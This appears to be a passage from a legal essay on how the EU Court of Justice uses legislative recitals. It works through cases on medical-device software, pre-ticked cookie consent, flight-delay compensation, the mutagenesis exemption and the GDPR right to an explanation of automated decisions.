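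The directive on medical devices defined a device as any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The definition excluded articles that achieve their main effect "in or on the human body" by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, as drugs do. The French court asked whether software that warns of dangerous doses but has no direct effect on the body could be a device.

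A 2007 amending directive added stand-alone software to the definition of a medical device. According to its Recital 6, software is a medical device in its own right when the manufacturer specifically intends it for one of the listed medical purposes, but general-purpose software used in a healthcare setting is not a medical device.

In *Snitem and Philips France v Premier ministre* (2017), the CJEU relied on Recital 6 to hold that software used in a medical context is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose. The court also inferred from the recital that the legislature cared about the purpose of software and not about how its effects reach the body. Software that compares a patient's data with a planned prescription to detect interactions or excessive doses is therefore a device for that function, while software that only stores records or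 displays the warnings in a drug's instructions is not.

The judges relied on Recital 6 along with several other arguments. The definition already named software, made the manufacturer's intention the criterion and did not require direct action on the body. The judges reasoned that adding such a requirement would have excluded much of the software that the 2007 directive was meant to include. Commission guidelines supported the same reading. The recital probably mattered most for general-purpose software, which the definition excludes only by implication.

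The Court used Recital 6 of the amending directive to interpret the amended directive. The recitals of the 2026 amending regulation can explain the changed articles of the AI Act in the same way.

### Pre-ticked boxes

Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery in 2013. The entry page had a pre-ticked box consenting to cookies that tracked users' browsing for advertising, and users who didn't want the cookies had to untick it. A German federation of consumer organisations sued, and the German Federal Court of Justice asked whether a pre-ticked box could produce valid consent.

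Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, by a statement or a "clear affirmative action". The article doesn't mention boxes, but Recital 32 states that "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" should not constitute consent. In a case about pre-ticked boxes, the recital matches the facts so closely that it seems to decide the outcome.

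The GDPR didn't settle the case alone, because the lottery took place before it applied. The federation wanted an order covering the company's future conduct, so the judges had to consider both the old law and the new. They started with the old law, under which a website could store cookies only if the user had "given his or her consent". The CJEU held that this wording suggests an action by the user. The 1995 data protection directive defined consent as an "indication" of wishes and required it to be unambiguous. A box left ticked doesn't meet that requirement, since the user may never have noticed it. The drafting history supported this view, because a 2009 amendment had replaced a right to refuse cookies with a requirement of consent.

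The Court then turned to the GDPR and held that the same interpretation applied "a fortiori", or with even more reason. It cited the stricter wording of Article 4(11) before Recital 32, which confirmed a result that the articles already supported. A recital in the 2002 directive on electronic privacy had a somewhat larger part in the reasoning. It gave ticking a box as an example of consent, and the Court used it to analyse the old wording.

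Under the GDPR alone, a company could still have argued that a user who leaves the box ticked and then clicks "enter" has acted affirmatively. Planet49 relied on the click. The Court answered that consent must be specific, so clicking to join a lottery isn't consent to cookies. The Court also based this answer on the article's requirements. Recital 32 would have made that conclusion easier to reach, but a lower court or regulator can now cite the ruling without relying on the recital.

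### A broken engine

Friederike Wallentin-Hermann learned five minutes before departure that Alitalia had cancelled her flight from Vienna to Rome. Engineers had found a complex defect in the turbine the day before. She claimed 250 euros under the EU regulation on air passengers' rights. Article 5(3) exempts an airline from paying if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the cancellation and the airline could not have avoided them by taking all reasonable measures, but no article defines that term.

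Recital 14 helps airlines. It lists political instability, bad weather, security risks, strikes and "unexpected flight safety shortcomings" as cases in which extraordinary circumstances "may, in particular, occur". A turbine defect found overnight seems to fit the last category.

The CJEU accepted that a technical problem can be a shortcoming of this kind, but held that the list was "only indicative". The listed events are not themselves extraordinary circumstances, but may produce them. A problem is extraordinary only if, like the listed events, it isn't inherent in the airline's normal activity and is beyond its actual control. Airlines constantly deal with technical faults, so an engine defect normally fails this test, though it can pass if its cause lies outside the airline's ordinary business.

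Article 5(3) is a derogation from passengers' right to compensation, and the judges also relied on the rule that courts must interpret derogations strictly, especially in consumer protection. Recitals 1 and 2 of the same regulation set out the aim of a high level of protection for passengers, which counted against the reading of Recital 14 that favoured the airline.

Alitalia could not treat the listed examples as automatic excuses, but the list shaped the Court's test because the judges looked for what the examples had in common. A recital with different examples might have led to a different test.

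### What gives a recital influence

Specific wording helps a recital settle what a rule means. Recital 150 refers to a concept on which the Court has long experience, and Recital 32 names pre-ticked boxes. Recital 14 lists specific events, but the words "may, in particular" leave open whether any given event excuses the airline. Under Recital 15 of the same regulation, extraordinary circumstances "should be deemed to exist" when an air traffic management decision causes a long delay, even though the airline took all reasonable measures. An airline could rely on this firmer wording with much more confidence.

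A recital also needs a clear provision to explain, preferably a single open word or phrase. Recital 150 explains "undertaking", and Recital 6 explains the definition of a device. The third factor is agreement with the act's purpose. A broad meaning of "undertaking" makes fines more of a deterrent, which is the aim of Article 83, whereas a broad meaning of "extraordinary circumstances" would have weakened the protection the passenger regulation was meant to provide. A recital that enlarges an exception is therefore less likely to settle a rule's meaning.

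One argument based on the recital on fines succeeded and another failed in the same judgment. German law allowed authorities to fine a company only if they could first attribute the breach to an identified person, such as one of its representatives. According to the referring court, most German academic writing used the competition-law concept of an undertaking to avoid this requirement. If the economic unit itself is liable, the acts of all its authorised employees count as its own, and authorities don't need to identify a guilty manager.

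The CJEU rejected this argument, although it had specific wording and a sound purpose behind it, since direct liability makes fines more effective. The court held that the concept of an undertaking has "no bearing" on whether an authority may fine a company, because Articles 58(2) and 83 regulate that question exhaustively. Recital 150 concerns only the calculation of fines. It lacked an anchor provision for this second use, and its wording and purpose didn't make up for that. Those who relied on the recital still got the result they wanted, because the judges derived the company's direct liability from the articles, chiefly from the definition of a "controller" (whoever decides why and how to process personal data), which expressly includes legal persons.

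In TX's case over family benefits, Recital 24 was just as specific and had no open term to explain. A few judgments can't establish a reliable ranking, but they suggest that having a provision to anchor a recital matters more than how precisely the recital is worded. They also suggest that Klimas and Vaiciukaite went too far when they wrote that a clear recital "will control" an ambiguous provision. Recital 150 did control the meaning of "undertaking" for fines, but Recital 6 was one argument among several, and Recital 32 added little to a conclusion the judges had already reached.

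### Finding the anchor by computer

EU acts rarely indicate which article a recital explains, so readers have to work it out. Humphreys, Santos and colleagues tested whether a computer could match recitals to articles by comparing their vocabulary, in *Mapping Recitals to Normative Provisions in EU Legislation to Assist Legal Interpretation* (2015). They had noticed that many recitals give a reason followed by a short rule-like statement, which an article then sets out in more detail, often in the same words.

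The program turned each recital and article into a list of its words, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that text and rare elsewhere. It calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, a measure that runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions, and counted pairs above a chosen threshold as matches. The researchers compared the results with a list of correct matches that one of them had drawn up, largely from case law and official guidance, and another had checked.

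They tested the 2001 copyright directive, the 1995 data protection directive and the passenger regulation from the Wallentin-Hermann case, using a threshold of 0.1.

| Act | Pairs compared | Correct matches | Matches found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright directive | 549 | 31 | 24 | 66 |
| Data protection directive | 2,376 | 60 | 48 | 182 |
| Passenger regulation | 375 | 22 | 15 | 58 |

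The program found 68% to 80% of the correct matches, but about three in four of its proposed matches were wrong. A threshold of 0.16 removed more than half of the false matches but also some correct ones. Giving triple weight to words from an article's title made little difference. Reducing words to their dictionary forms raised the share of correct matches found in the copyright directive to 87% but also produced more false matches.

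Humphreys and colleagues reported accuracy of up to 97% but warned that this overstates the program's performance, since most pairs of recitals and articles don't match. In the copyright directive, a program that proposed no matches at all would have been 94% accurate, the same as their program at the higher threshold. They argued, more modestly, that someone studying that directive could use the program to check 90 suggested pairs instead of all 549, or about 10 recitals per article instead of 61, but would miss seven correct matches.

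Even that case has weaknesses. The researcher identified some of the correct matches by noticing similar wording, which favours a program that looks for similar wording. Many general recitals could not sensibly be matched to any article. The program also compared whole articles, although an anchor provision may be a single paragraph or even one word.

The largest gap is that the researchers removed definitions from the test, because they found that the recitals gave no insight into them. But the anchor provisions in *Planet49* and *Snitem* were the definitions of consent and of a medical device.

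## When recitals have added to or narrowed the text

The Court's formula is that a recital cannot create a rule or take away what an article grants, but in two well-known disputes the judges came close to allowing this. Air passengers gained a right to compensation that no article expressly gives them, and plant breeders lost part of an exemption from safety rules. Lawyers who want a recital to do more than explain a word usually cite one of these cases, but in each, other legal arguments also supported the result.

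### Compensation for late flights

In March 2005 two Air France passengers travelling from Mexico City to Vienna arrived 22 hours late. That July, Christopher Sturgeon and his family flew from Toronto to Frankfurt with Condor and arrived about 25 hours late. Each passenger claimed 600 euros under the EU regulation on air passengers' rights.

The regulation deals with cancellation and delay separately. Article 5 gives passengers on a cancelled flight a right to the fixed sums in Article 7, which are 250, 400 or 600 euros depending on the distance. Article 6, on delay, entitles passengers to meals, phone calls and, where necessary, a hotel, and to a ticket refund once the delay reaches five hours, but it doesn't mention Article 7.

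In *Sturgeon & Ors* (2009), the European Court of Justice first refused to treat a long delay as a cancellation. A flight that operates according to its original planning is only delayed, however late it leaves. That seemed to end the claims, but the Court then reached compensation by another route:

1. The wording doesn't expressly give delayed passengers compensation. But a court must also consider context and purpose, and must take account of an act's reasons, because the operative part (its rules) is "indissociably linked" to them.
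2. Recital 15 treats an air traffic management decision that causes a long delay as an extraordinary circumstance. Extraordinary circumstances release an airline from paying compensation, so the legislature must have thought that a long delay could give rise to compensation.
3. Recitals 1 to 4 seek a high level of protection for passengers, and Recital 2 names long delay alongside cancellation as a cause of serious trouble. Courts also read passengers' rights broadly.
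4. Judges must interpret an act, as far as possible, so that it remains valid. An act that breaches equal treatment is invalid, and equal treatment requires the same rule for comparable situations unless there is an objective reason to distinguish them.
5. Passengers on delayed and cancelled flights suffer the same harm, an irreversible loss of time, and no objective reason justifies compensating only one group.
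6. After a last-minute cancellation, the airline avoids paying only if the replacement flight leaves no more than one hour early and arrives less than two hours late. A passenger who loses three hours or more therefore always receives compensation, so a passenger who arrives three hours late on a delayed flight should too.

Recital 15 played a smaller role in this case than its reputation suggests. The Court concluded from the recitals and the broad reading of rights only that it "cannot automatically be presumed" that delayed passengers have no claim. It then based the right on equal treatment and took the three-hour threshold from an article. At the end, it returned to Recital 15 to confirm that a "long delay" must include one of three hours.

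The recital also helped the airlines. Article 5(3) provides the defence of extraordinary circumstances only for cancellations, and the Court extended it to delays.

The equal treatment isn't exact. A passenger whose replacement flight leaves on time and arrives two and a half hours late gets compensation, while one whose original flight arrives equally late gets nothing. At three hours every re-routed passenger has a claim, but some have one earlier.

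### Did the judges legislate?

Many lawyers thought the Court had rewritten the legislation in *Sturgeon*. According to Solicitors Journal, the regulation distinguished fairly carefully between delay and cancellation, and the legislature could easily have provided compensation for long delays. The magazine doubted that equal treatment could legitimately be used to rewrite the legislation. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the Court in the case, had warned that setting a number of hours was a task for the legislature.

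The Court had also considered Recital 15 earlier, in *IATA and ELFAA* (C-344/04, 2006). Airline associations challenged the regulation partly because its recitals suggested a general defence of extraordinary circumstances, while Article 6 gave no such defence to the duty to look after delayed passengers. The Court replied that a preamble cannot justify derogating from an act's provisions, and that the articles on cancellation and delay were "entirely unambiguous". Mondaq's legal commentary *EU Regulation 261 and compensation for delay* asks why judges who had found the provisions so clear were prepared to read significant implied obligations into them three years later.

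Part of the answer is that the 2006 case concerned meals and hotels, which Article 6 covers expressly, while the 2009 case concerned compensation, which Article 6 does not mention. Silence leaves more room for interpretation than a contrary rule. But the regulation treats delay and cancellation separately, which suggests that the silence was deliberate. The Court treated the missing condition in TX's case about family benefits as deliberate too.

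The English barrister Anthony Speaight, who cites the later *Nelson* judgment among his examples, objects more broadly that judges make the law less predictable when they adopt forced meanings, which readers don't expect. He considers predictability the first characteristic of the rule of law. His objection applies especially to recitals, because a company that has checked every article may still not know what a court will take from the preamble.

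### The Court's answer in Nelson

Courts in Germany and England soon referred questions about *Sturgeon* to the Court. In the German case, the Nelson family had arrived in Frankfurt from Lagos more than 24 hours late, and Lufthansa argued before a Cologne court that the *Sturgeon* judges had exceeded their powers. In the English case, TUI Travel, British Airways, easyJet and the International Air Transport Association had asked the Civil Aviation Authority to confirm that it would not require compensation for delays. The authority refused because it considered itself bound by *Sturgeon*.

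In *Nelson and Others* (2012), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Justice, a larger formation that hears important cases, confirmed the right to compensation for long delays. It conceded that no provision expressly grants this right and based it on equal treatment and the article on re-routing. It also drew support from recital 3, which states that too many passengers suffer cancellations without warning and long delays. The judges took this to imply that the two cause equivalent inconvenience. They mentioned recital 15 only when discussing the airlines' defence, and no longer inferred the right from that defence.

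So the Court reached the same result without the argument that had attracted the most criticism, which is good evidence that Recital 15 was not essential in 2009. The omission also leaves the Court's account of legislative intent rather thin. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Compensation for flight delays* (2012) points out that the paragraphs the judges cited on intent deal mainly with equal treatment and otherwise offer little more than Recital 3.

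The airlines also argued that the ruling breached legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know their rights and obligations. The Court answered that airlines could not invoke legal certainty against the requirements of equal treatment, and that everyone had known since *Sturgeon* that compensation began at three hours. The second answer shows only that the law was clear after 2009, but the airlines were complaining that nobody could have found the rule in the regulation before then. The Court still declined to limit its ruling to future flights.

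In assessing cost, the judges relied on data showing that fewer than 0.15% of flights had delays that entitled passengers to compensation. In January 2024, the Court still cited *Sturgeon* on passengers' loss of time in a case against Laudamotion and Ryanair.

The airlines had the better argument about the text. If the regulation breached equal treatment, the Court could have declared it invalid in part and left the legislature to choose between extending compensation, reducing it and setting a different threshold. The duty to interpret an act so that it stays valid applies only "as far as possible", and critics think the wording did not allow the Court's interpretation. The Court's best defence is the practical risk that striking down the provisions would have left passengers on cancelled flights, as well as delayed ones, without compensation under a regulation meant to protect them.

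### An exemption for mutagenesis

Directive 2001/18 governs the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, it requires authorisation after an environmental risk assessment, as well as traceability, labelling and monitoring. Article 3(1) exempts organisms produced by the techniques listed in an annex, and the first item on the list is the single word "mutagenesis".

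Mutagenesis alters an organism's genes without, in principle, inserting foreign DNA. Breeders have long done this at random, by exposing plants to chemicals or radiation and keeping the useful mutants. Newer techniques change a chosen gene directly. In 2015 the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight associations challenged France's exemption for mutagenesis in court. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the Court of Justice whether the directive also exempted the newer techniques.

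Under the annex itself, exempt techniques must not involve recombinant nucleic acid molecules (DNA or RNA joined together in a laboratory) or GMOs made by techniques outside the list. Advocate General Michal Bobek treated this as the only condition. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EU’s Highest Court Issues Advisory Opinion Supporting Exemption of Directed Mutagenesis Products* explains that, on his reading, any mutagenesis that met it was exempt, however new.

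Recital 17, by contrast, says the directive should not cover organisms made with "certain techniques" that are long established in several uses and have "a long safety record". None of the directive's articles repeats these words.

In *Confédération paysanne* (C-528/16, 2018), the Grand Chamber limited the mutagenesis exemption to techniques that meet Recital 17's description. It reasoned that organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs, so the exemption is a derogation from the directive's safety rules and courts must read it strictly. The court used Recital 17 to determine which techniques the legislature meant, because the word "mutagenesis" alone did not settle this. It also reasoned that the new techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that exempting them would undermine the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment. Article 1 ties that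 aim to the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before science has proved it.

Testbiotech (2018), a German group critical of genetic engineering, supports the same reading with a historical argument. Recital 17 dates from the previous directive, adopted in 1990. Apart from some methods of cell fusion, the only technique with a long safety record in 1990 or 2001 was mutagenesis with chemicals or radiation. Testbiotech argues that the recital can have an effect only if it limits the exemption to such mutagenesis.

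But a recital can have an effect without setting a condition. Recital 17 may only explain why the legislature listed the techniques in the annex, in which case "certain techniques" means those in the annex, and anything that counts as mutagenesis is exempt. A point that was decisive in TX's case also supports Bobek's reading. The legislature had written a condition into the binding text, which suggests it wanted no others.

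The Court's choice is easier to defend as a reading of an exemption from safety rules than as a reading of one word. Without Recital 17, the Court could still have excluded the new techniques from the exemption by reading it strictly and applying the precautionary principle. But it would have needed another basis for the boundary, because its two-part criterion, conventional use and a long safety record, came almost word for word from the recital.

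### What the 2023 ruling changed

Courts soon had to interpret that criterion. Breeders can apply chemicals or radiation to whole plants or seeds (*in vivo*) or to cells in a laboratory dish (*in vitro*), from which they grow plants. In 2020 the Conseil d'État concluded from the 2018 judgment that organisms produced by random mutagenesis *in vitro* fell under the GMO rules. According to the campaign group GMWatch, the French government didn't implement this decision, so the associations sued again and the Conseil d'État referred a second case.

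*Techniques of genetic modification* (2023) is the European Court of Justice's press release on its judgment in C-688/21. It reports that if breeders have conventionally used a technique in a number of *in vivo* applications, with a long safety record in those applications, organisms made by using it *in vitro* are exempt too. According to *European Court of Justice clarifies the non-GMO status of in-vitro mutagenesis*, by the European seed industry association Euroseeds, a method can share the exemption if its genetic modifications don't differ in nature or rate of occurrence from those of the established technique.

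The 2023 ruling kept the two-part criterion but changed how courts apply it. After the 2018 judgment, a national court could think that any departure from traditional practice took a method outside the exemption. Since 2023, a departure has that effect only if it is likely to produce different kinds of genetic change, or genetic changes at a different rate. Euroseeds welcomed the change as much more science-based than the 2018 judgment, which it thought had looked only at the process. GMWatch instead stressed that the Court had reaffirmed the criterion and called it "closely linked to the very objective of that legislation".

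By this stage, judges and parties were arguing over the meaning of "a long safety record" as if the phrase were in an article. Formally, the criterion bound them because the Court had read it into Article 3(1) in 2018. For a breeder deciding whether a new plant needed authorisation, it made no practical difference whether the criterion came from a recital or an article.

The two rulings also show how narrowly courts read a safety exemption. Courts limit it to the cases its reason covers but no further, which is why old methods in new settings stayed exempt. The legislature often gives that reason only in a recital. Opponents of a broad exemption for AI models that a company uses only internally could argue for limiting it in the same way. Article 1 of the AI Act does seek a high level of protection for health and safety, but it also aims to support innovation and, unlike Article 1 of the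 GMO directive, doesn't mention the precautionary principle.

### Where "indissociably linked" comes from

The Court's phrase in *Sturgeon* goes back at least to a 1997 case about subsidies. TWD, a Bavarian yarn maker, had received unlawful state aid in the early 1980s and had not repaid it. When Germany planned further aid, the Commission adopted decisions that declared the new aid compatible with the common market in Article 1 and prohibited payment in Article 2 until Germany had recovered the old aid. TWD relied on Article 1, which contained no condition, and argued that the grounds of a decision are only an aid to interpretation and cannot reverse its legal content.

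In *Textilwerke Deggendorf GmbH (TWD) v Commission of the European Communities* (1997), the European Court of Justice rejected the argument. It held that an act's operative part is inseparable from its reasons, so anyone interpreting it must take those reasons into account. Because the Commission had clearly explained that the old and new aid together would distort competition, it didn't matter that the approval and the suspension were in separate articles.

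*Italian Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (2004) extended the formula beyond individual decisions. Italy wanted to pay Solar Tech, a company it classed as small or medium-sized, a higher rate of aid. The Commission's guidelines on aid adopted the definition in one of its recommendations, under which a company counted as independent if large enterprises owned less than 25% of it. The European Court of Justice used the recommendation's recitals to identify the purpose of this independence test, which was to reserve the aid for firms whose size really is a handicap. A company could therefore satisfy the 25% rule and still fail the test because it belonged in reality to a large group.

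The *Sturgeon* judges then applied the formula to a regulation. They cited another state aid judgment from 2004 and didn't explain why a principle developed for Commission acts should govern legislation.

The case for treating a decision's preamble as inseparable from its operative part may be weaker for legislation. The Commission writes both parts of a decision, usually for one addressee and about one set of facts, and the operative part may make little sense alone. TWD could not have understood the purpose of Article 2 without the preamble. A recital in legislation may instead record a demand that the Parliament or the Council refused to put in an article. Treating such a recital as inseparable from the articles would give partial effect to the rejected demand.

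The formula nonetheless holds for legislation in the modest sense that judges should take account of an act's reasons, as the Court does whenever it interprets a provision by its purpose. The stronger sense, in which clear reasons can qualify an unconditional article, doesn't carry over to legislation because it would contradict *Nilsson*, where the Court held that a preamble cannot be a ground for derogating from an act. The Grand Chamber didn't repeat the formula when it re-established the passengers' right in *Nelson*, which suggests that the right never depended on it.

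### What the successful recitals had in common

The recitals that failed in earlier cases were often as clear as those that succeeded. They differed in what else pointed the same way.

| Case | What the recital would have done | What else the judges had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Casa* | Extended a time limit for storage aid | No article in the 1976 regulation on the time limit | Failed |
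| *IATA and ELFAA* | Given airlines a defence to the duty to assist delayed passengers | Aim of protecting passengers, which pointed against it | Failed |
| *Puppinck* | Added a duty to present conclusions separately | An article that required only the conclusions | Failed |
| *TX* | Reduced a worker's right to family benefits | Exhaustive list of exceptions; equal treatment as the general rule | Failed |
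| *Sturgeon* | Supported compensation for long delays | Equal treatment; protective aim; broad reading of rights | Succeeded |
| *Confédération paysanne* | Narrowed an exemption from safety rules | Precautionary principle; protective aim; strict reading of derogations | Succeeded |

A legal principle that ranks above the act itself also supported each recital that succeeded. Equal treatment is a general principle of EU law, and the precautionary principle appears in the treaty provisions on the environment. The legislature cannot set either aside in a regulation, so the judges had a reason to stretch the text that didn't depend on the recital. Casa had no comparable principle to rely on.

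Both acts also had a protective purpose, and each recital served it. That alone is probably not enough for a recital to add to or narrow the text. In *Puppinck*, the organisers wanted a rule that would have helped citizens understand why the Commission had rejected their initiative, but the Court did not accept it.

It also matters whether a recital broadens or narrows a provision. Courts already interpret exemptions strictly and rights broadly, and Recital 17 narrowed an exemption while Recital 15 supported a right. But TX's opponents wanted a recital to narrow a right. Recital 39 of the 2026 amending regulation, on units of an AI product sold after the deadline, would enlarge an exemption, so *Confédération paysanne* does not help its supporters.

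### How much two cases can prove

These conditions fit the decided cases partly because they were drawn from them, and two successes are a small sample. Lawyers also remember *Sturgeon* and *Confédération paysanne* because the outcomes were surprising, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often such arguments work in routine disputes. The Court has never listed the conditions or declared them sufficient.

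*Confédération paysanne* is a stronger precedent on recitals than *Sturgeon*. *Nelson* confirmed the passengers' right without the inference from Recital 15, so *Sturgeon* is better authority on equal treatment than on recitals. In *Confédération paysanne*, the recital supplied the test that decides which techniques are exempt. A Grand Chamber adopted that test, and another applied it in 2023. A future court could still distinguish the case because "mutagenesis" was an undefined word in an annex and the environmental treaty rules required caution.

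A cautious lawyer could rely on the narrower proposition that a court may take a limit from a recital when an article contains an exemption from safety rules and both a higher principle and the act's purpose require that exemption to be limited. The argument is much weaker for a freestanding duty, because there is no exemption to limit. The Court did not order a company to do anything on the authority of a recital alone in either case.

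## The right to an explanation of automated decisions

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision only in a recital, and lawyers argued for years about whether companies had to honour it. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that people have this right, but it based the right on an article and used the recital as support. No other expectation about automated systems that appears only in a recital has been tested as fully.

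Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Article 22(2) allows such decisions where a contract requires them, where the person has explicitly consented, or where EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) requires "suitable measures" to protect the person, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Recital 71 repeats these safeguards and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

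Article 15 separately lets people ask what a company does with their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone subject to automated decision-making can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that companies must give without being asked, and none of the three articles mentions an explanation.

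### The argument that no such right existed

In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told a machine-learning audience that the GDPR would create a right to explanation, and the press repeated the claim. A year later, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied with an argument that ran roughly as follows:

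1. An explanation can cover how a system works in general or why it reached a particular decision, and a company can give the second kind only after the decision. That second kind is what people had claimed.
2. Article 22(3) doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but a recital cannot itself be a rule, as the Court held in *Casa*.
3. Recitals can resolve ambiguities, and the list of minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) has none.
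4. The omission was deliberate. In 2013 the Parliament wanted the right in the article. The Council's 2014 draft put it in a recital, and the final text followed the Council.
5. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to inform people before any decision exists, so that information can only describe the system in general.
6. Article 15 uses identical words, and "envisaged consequences" looks to the future. It therefore has the same limit, even though people can invoke it after a decision.
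7. The 1995 data protection directive already gave people a right to know the "logic involved", and national authorities had mostly read it narrowly. In France and the UK, companies had to name the factors behind a decision but not their exact weights.

On this view, the GDPR gave people only a "right to be informed" about how a system works.

The argument is strong on Recital 71, and few recitals have such a clear record of negotiators moving a right out of an article. It is weaker on Article 15. The authors accepted that the wording of Article 15 alone could not settle the matter, because it sets no deadline for a request. They also wrote that courts might still create the right, either by holding that nobody can contest a decision without understanding it or by reading Article 15 broadly. They called the broad reading "plausible (but unlikely)".

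### The replies

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), argued that Articles 13 to 15 already contained a right to explanation, whatever it is called, and that both sides of the debate had focused on the wrong provisions. They read Article 22 and Recital 71 as support for this view. Under their functional test, information is "meaningful" if it lets an ordinary person do something with it, such as contest the decision or judge whether they have a discrimination claim. They also compared translations. The French text refers to useful information, for example, and the German word suggests information that is reliable or easy to understand.

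Their main objection was to the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model usually gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understands the model and has the input data can work out why it decided as it did. This is correct as far as it goes, but no company was likely to hand over a full account of its model. A partial account, such as a list of factors without their weights, can describe a system fairly and still leave a rejected applicant with no idea what went wrong. The functional test deals with this problem better, because it rules out a partial account that gives the applicant nothing to contest. (The premise is also weaker now than in 2017, since many language models choose their words partly at random.)

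Selbst and Powles thought the drafting history was inconclusive. The negotiators might have left the explanation out of Article 22 because Articles 12 to 15 already covered it. They also pointed out that Wachter and colleagues had dismissed Recital 71 as non-binding, yet relied on Recitals 47 and 63 to argue that trade secrets could sharply limit what companies must disclose.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar conclusion in the same year by reading Articles 13 to 15 and 22 as a system. In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists in the General Data Protection Regulation*, they argued that people must be able to understand both how an algorithm is built and how a company uses it. They added that Article 22 should still cover decisions in which the human role is merely nominal, and that data protection rights should generally prevail over trade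 secrets.

### SCHUFA: the score is a decision

The credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about OQ, a German consumer, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her what her score was and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

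That court asked whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22(1). If only the lender decided, SCHUFA would owe OQ no information about the logic, and the lender could not provide that information because it didn't have it.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The judges held that a credit score is a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. In Germany, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling closed a loophole that had worried Wachter and colleagues, in which a score could count as mere preparation for a human decision, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2014.

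The judges used recital 71 in two ways. One was to interpret "decision", which the GDPR doesn't define. They started from the article's wording and cited the recital to confirm that the term is broad. The recital states that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The CJEU also used Recital 71 more ambitiously, to interpret Article 22(2)(b), which requires national laws authorising automated decisions to lay down "suitable measures" to protect people. It held that, in the light of the recital, these measures must include appropriate statistical procedures, steps to minimise errors, and protection against discriminatory effects. Article 22 mentions none of these, although the GDPR's general principles of accuracy and security overlap with some of them. The Court therefore relied on the recital to give "suitable measures"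 specific content, which undermines the claim that the safeguards in Article 22 left nothing to interpret.

The judges then listed human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to challenge the decision. They gave no reason for leaving out an explanation of the decision, which Recital 71 lists in the same sentence as these three. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms, notes that the meaning of Article 15(1)(h) was not the main question in the case, and the Court did not address it.

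### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. In 2019 a federal court agreed that the agency had not done so. The agency had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

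CK then tried to enforce the judgment. The City of Vienna refused, because it thought the agency had done enough, and she challenged that refusal before the Vienna administrative court. The court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this Article 15(1)(h) required.

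In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU applied its usual method of considering wording, context and purpose. Depending on the language version, "meaningful" suggests that information should be useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and the Court treated these senses as complementary. The wording therefore covered all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which the agency had used CK's data to reach a specific result. Article 12 required the agency to present this information concisely and intelligibly.

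The judges held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), since someone who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly comment on it or contest it. They then turned to Recital 71 and found it "apparent" from that recital that the person affected must have the right to an explanation. They concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

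The Court would very likely have recognised a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* without Recital 71. The judgment cites the recital immediately before the word "therefore", which makes it look important, but the Court's argument from purpose was already complete by then. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) had also proposed the same right in almost the same words, deriving it from the need for information that people can understand and citing Recital 71 only afterwards. The recital probably made it easier to call the result a right to an explanation, and it strengthened the case for requiring an explanation of the individual decision as well as the system.

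Recital 71 lists an explanation among the Article 22 safeguards, and most of the early debate was about whether Article 22(3) could include a right to one. The Court instead used the recital to interpret Article 15. This gives the right a wider scope, because Article 15(1)(h), unlike Article 22(3), applies to decisions authorised by national law.

### What companies must explain, and what they can keep secret

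A company must now explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. This applies even if the system is complicated. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the CJEU considered neither concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Someone in CK's position might learn, for example, that a different address would have produced a passing score.

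Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the favourable result it had reported to CK differed from the one that lost her the contract. The Court did not adopt the expert's list of minimum disclosures. Richard de la Tour wanted the information to be complete enough for people to verify an objective link between the method and the result. The judgment doesn't repeat that test, so it is less clear how someone who suspects an explanation is false could show that it is.

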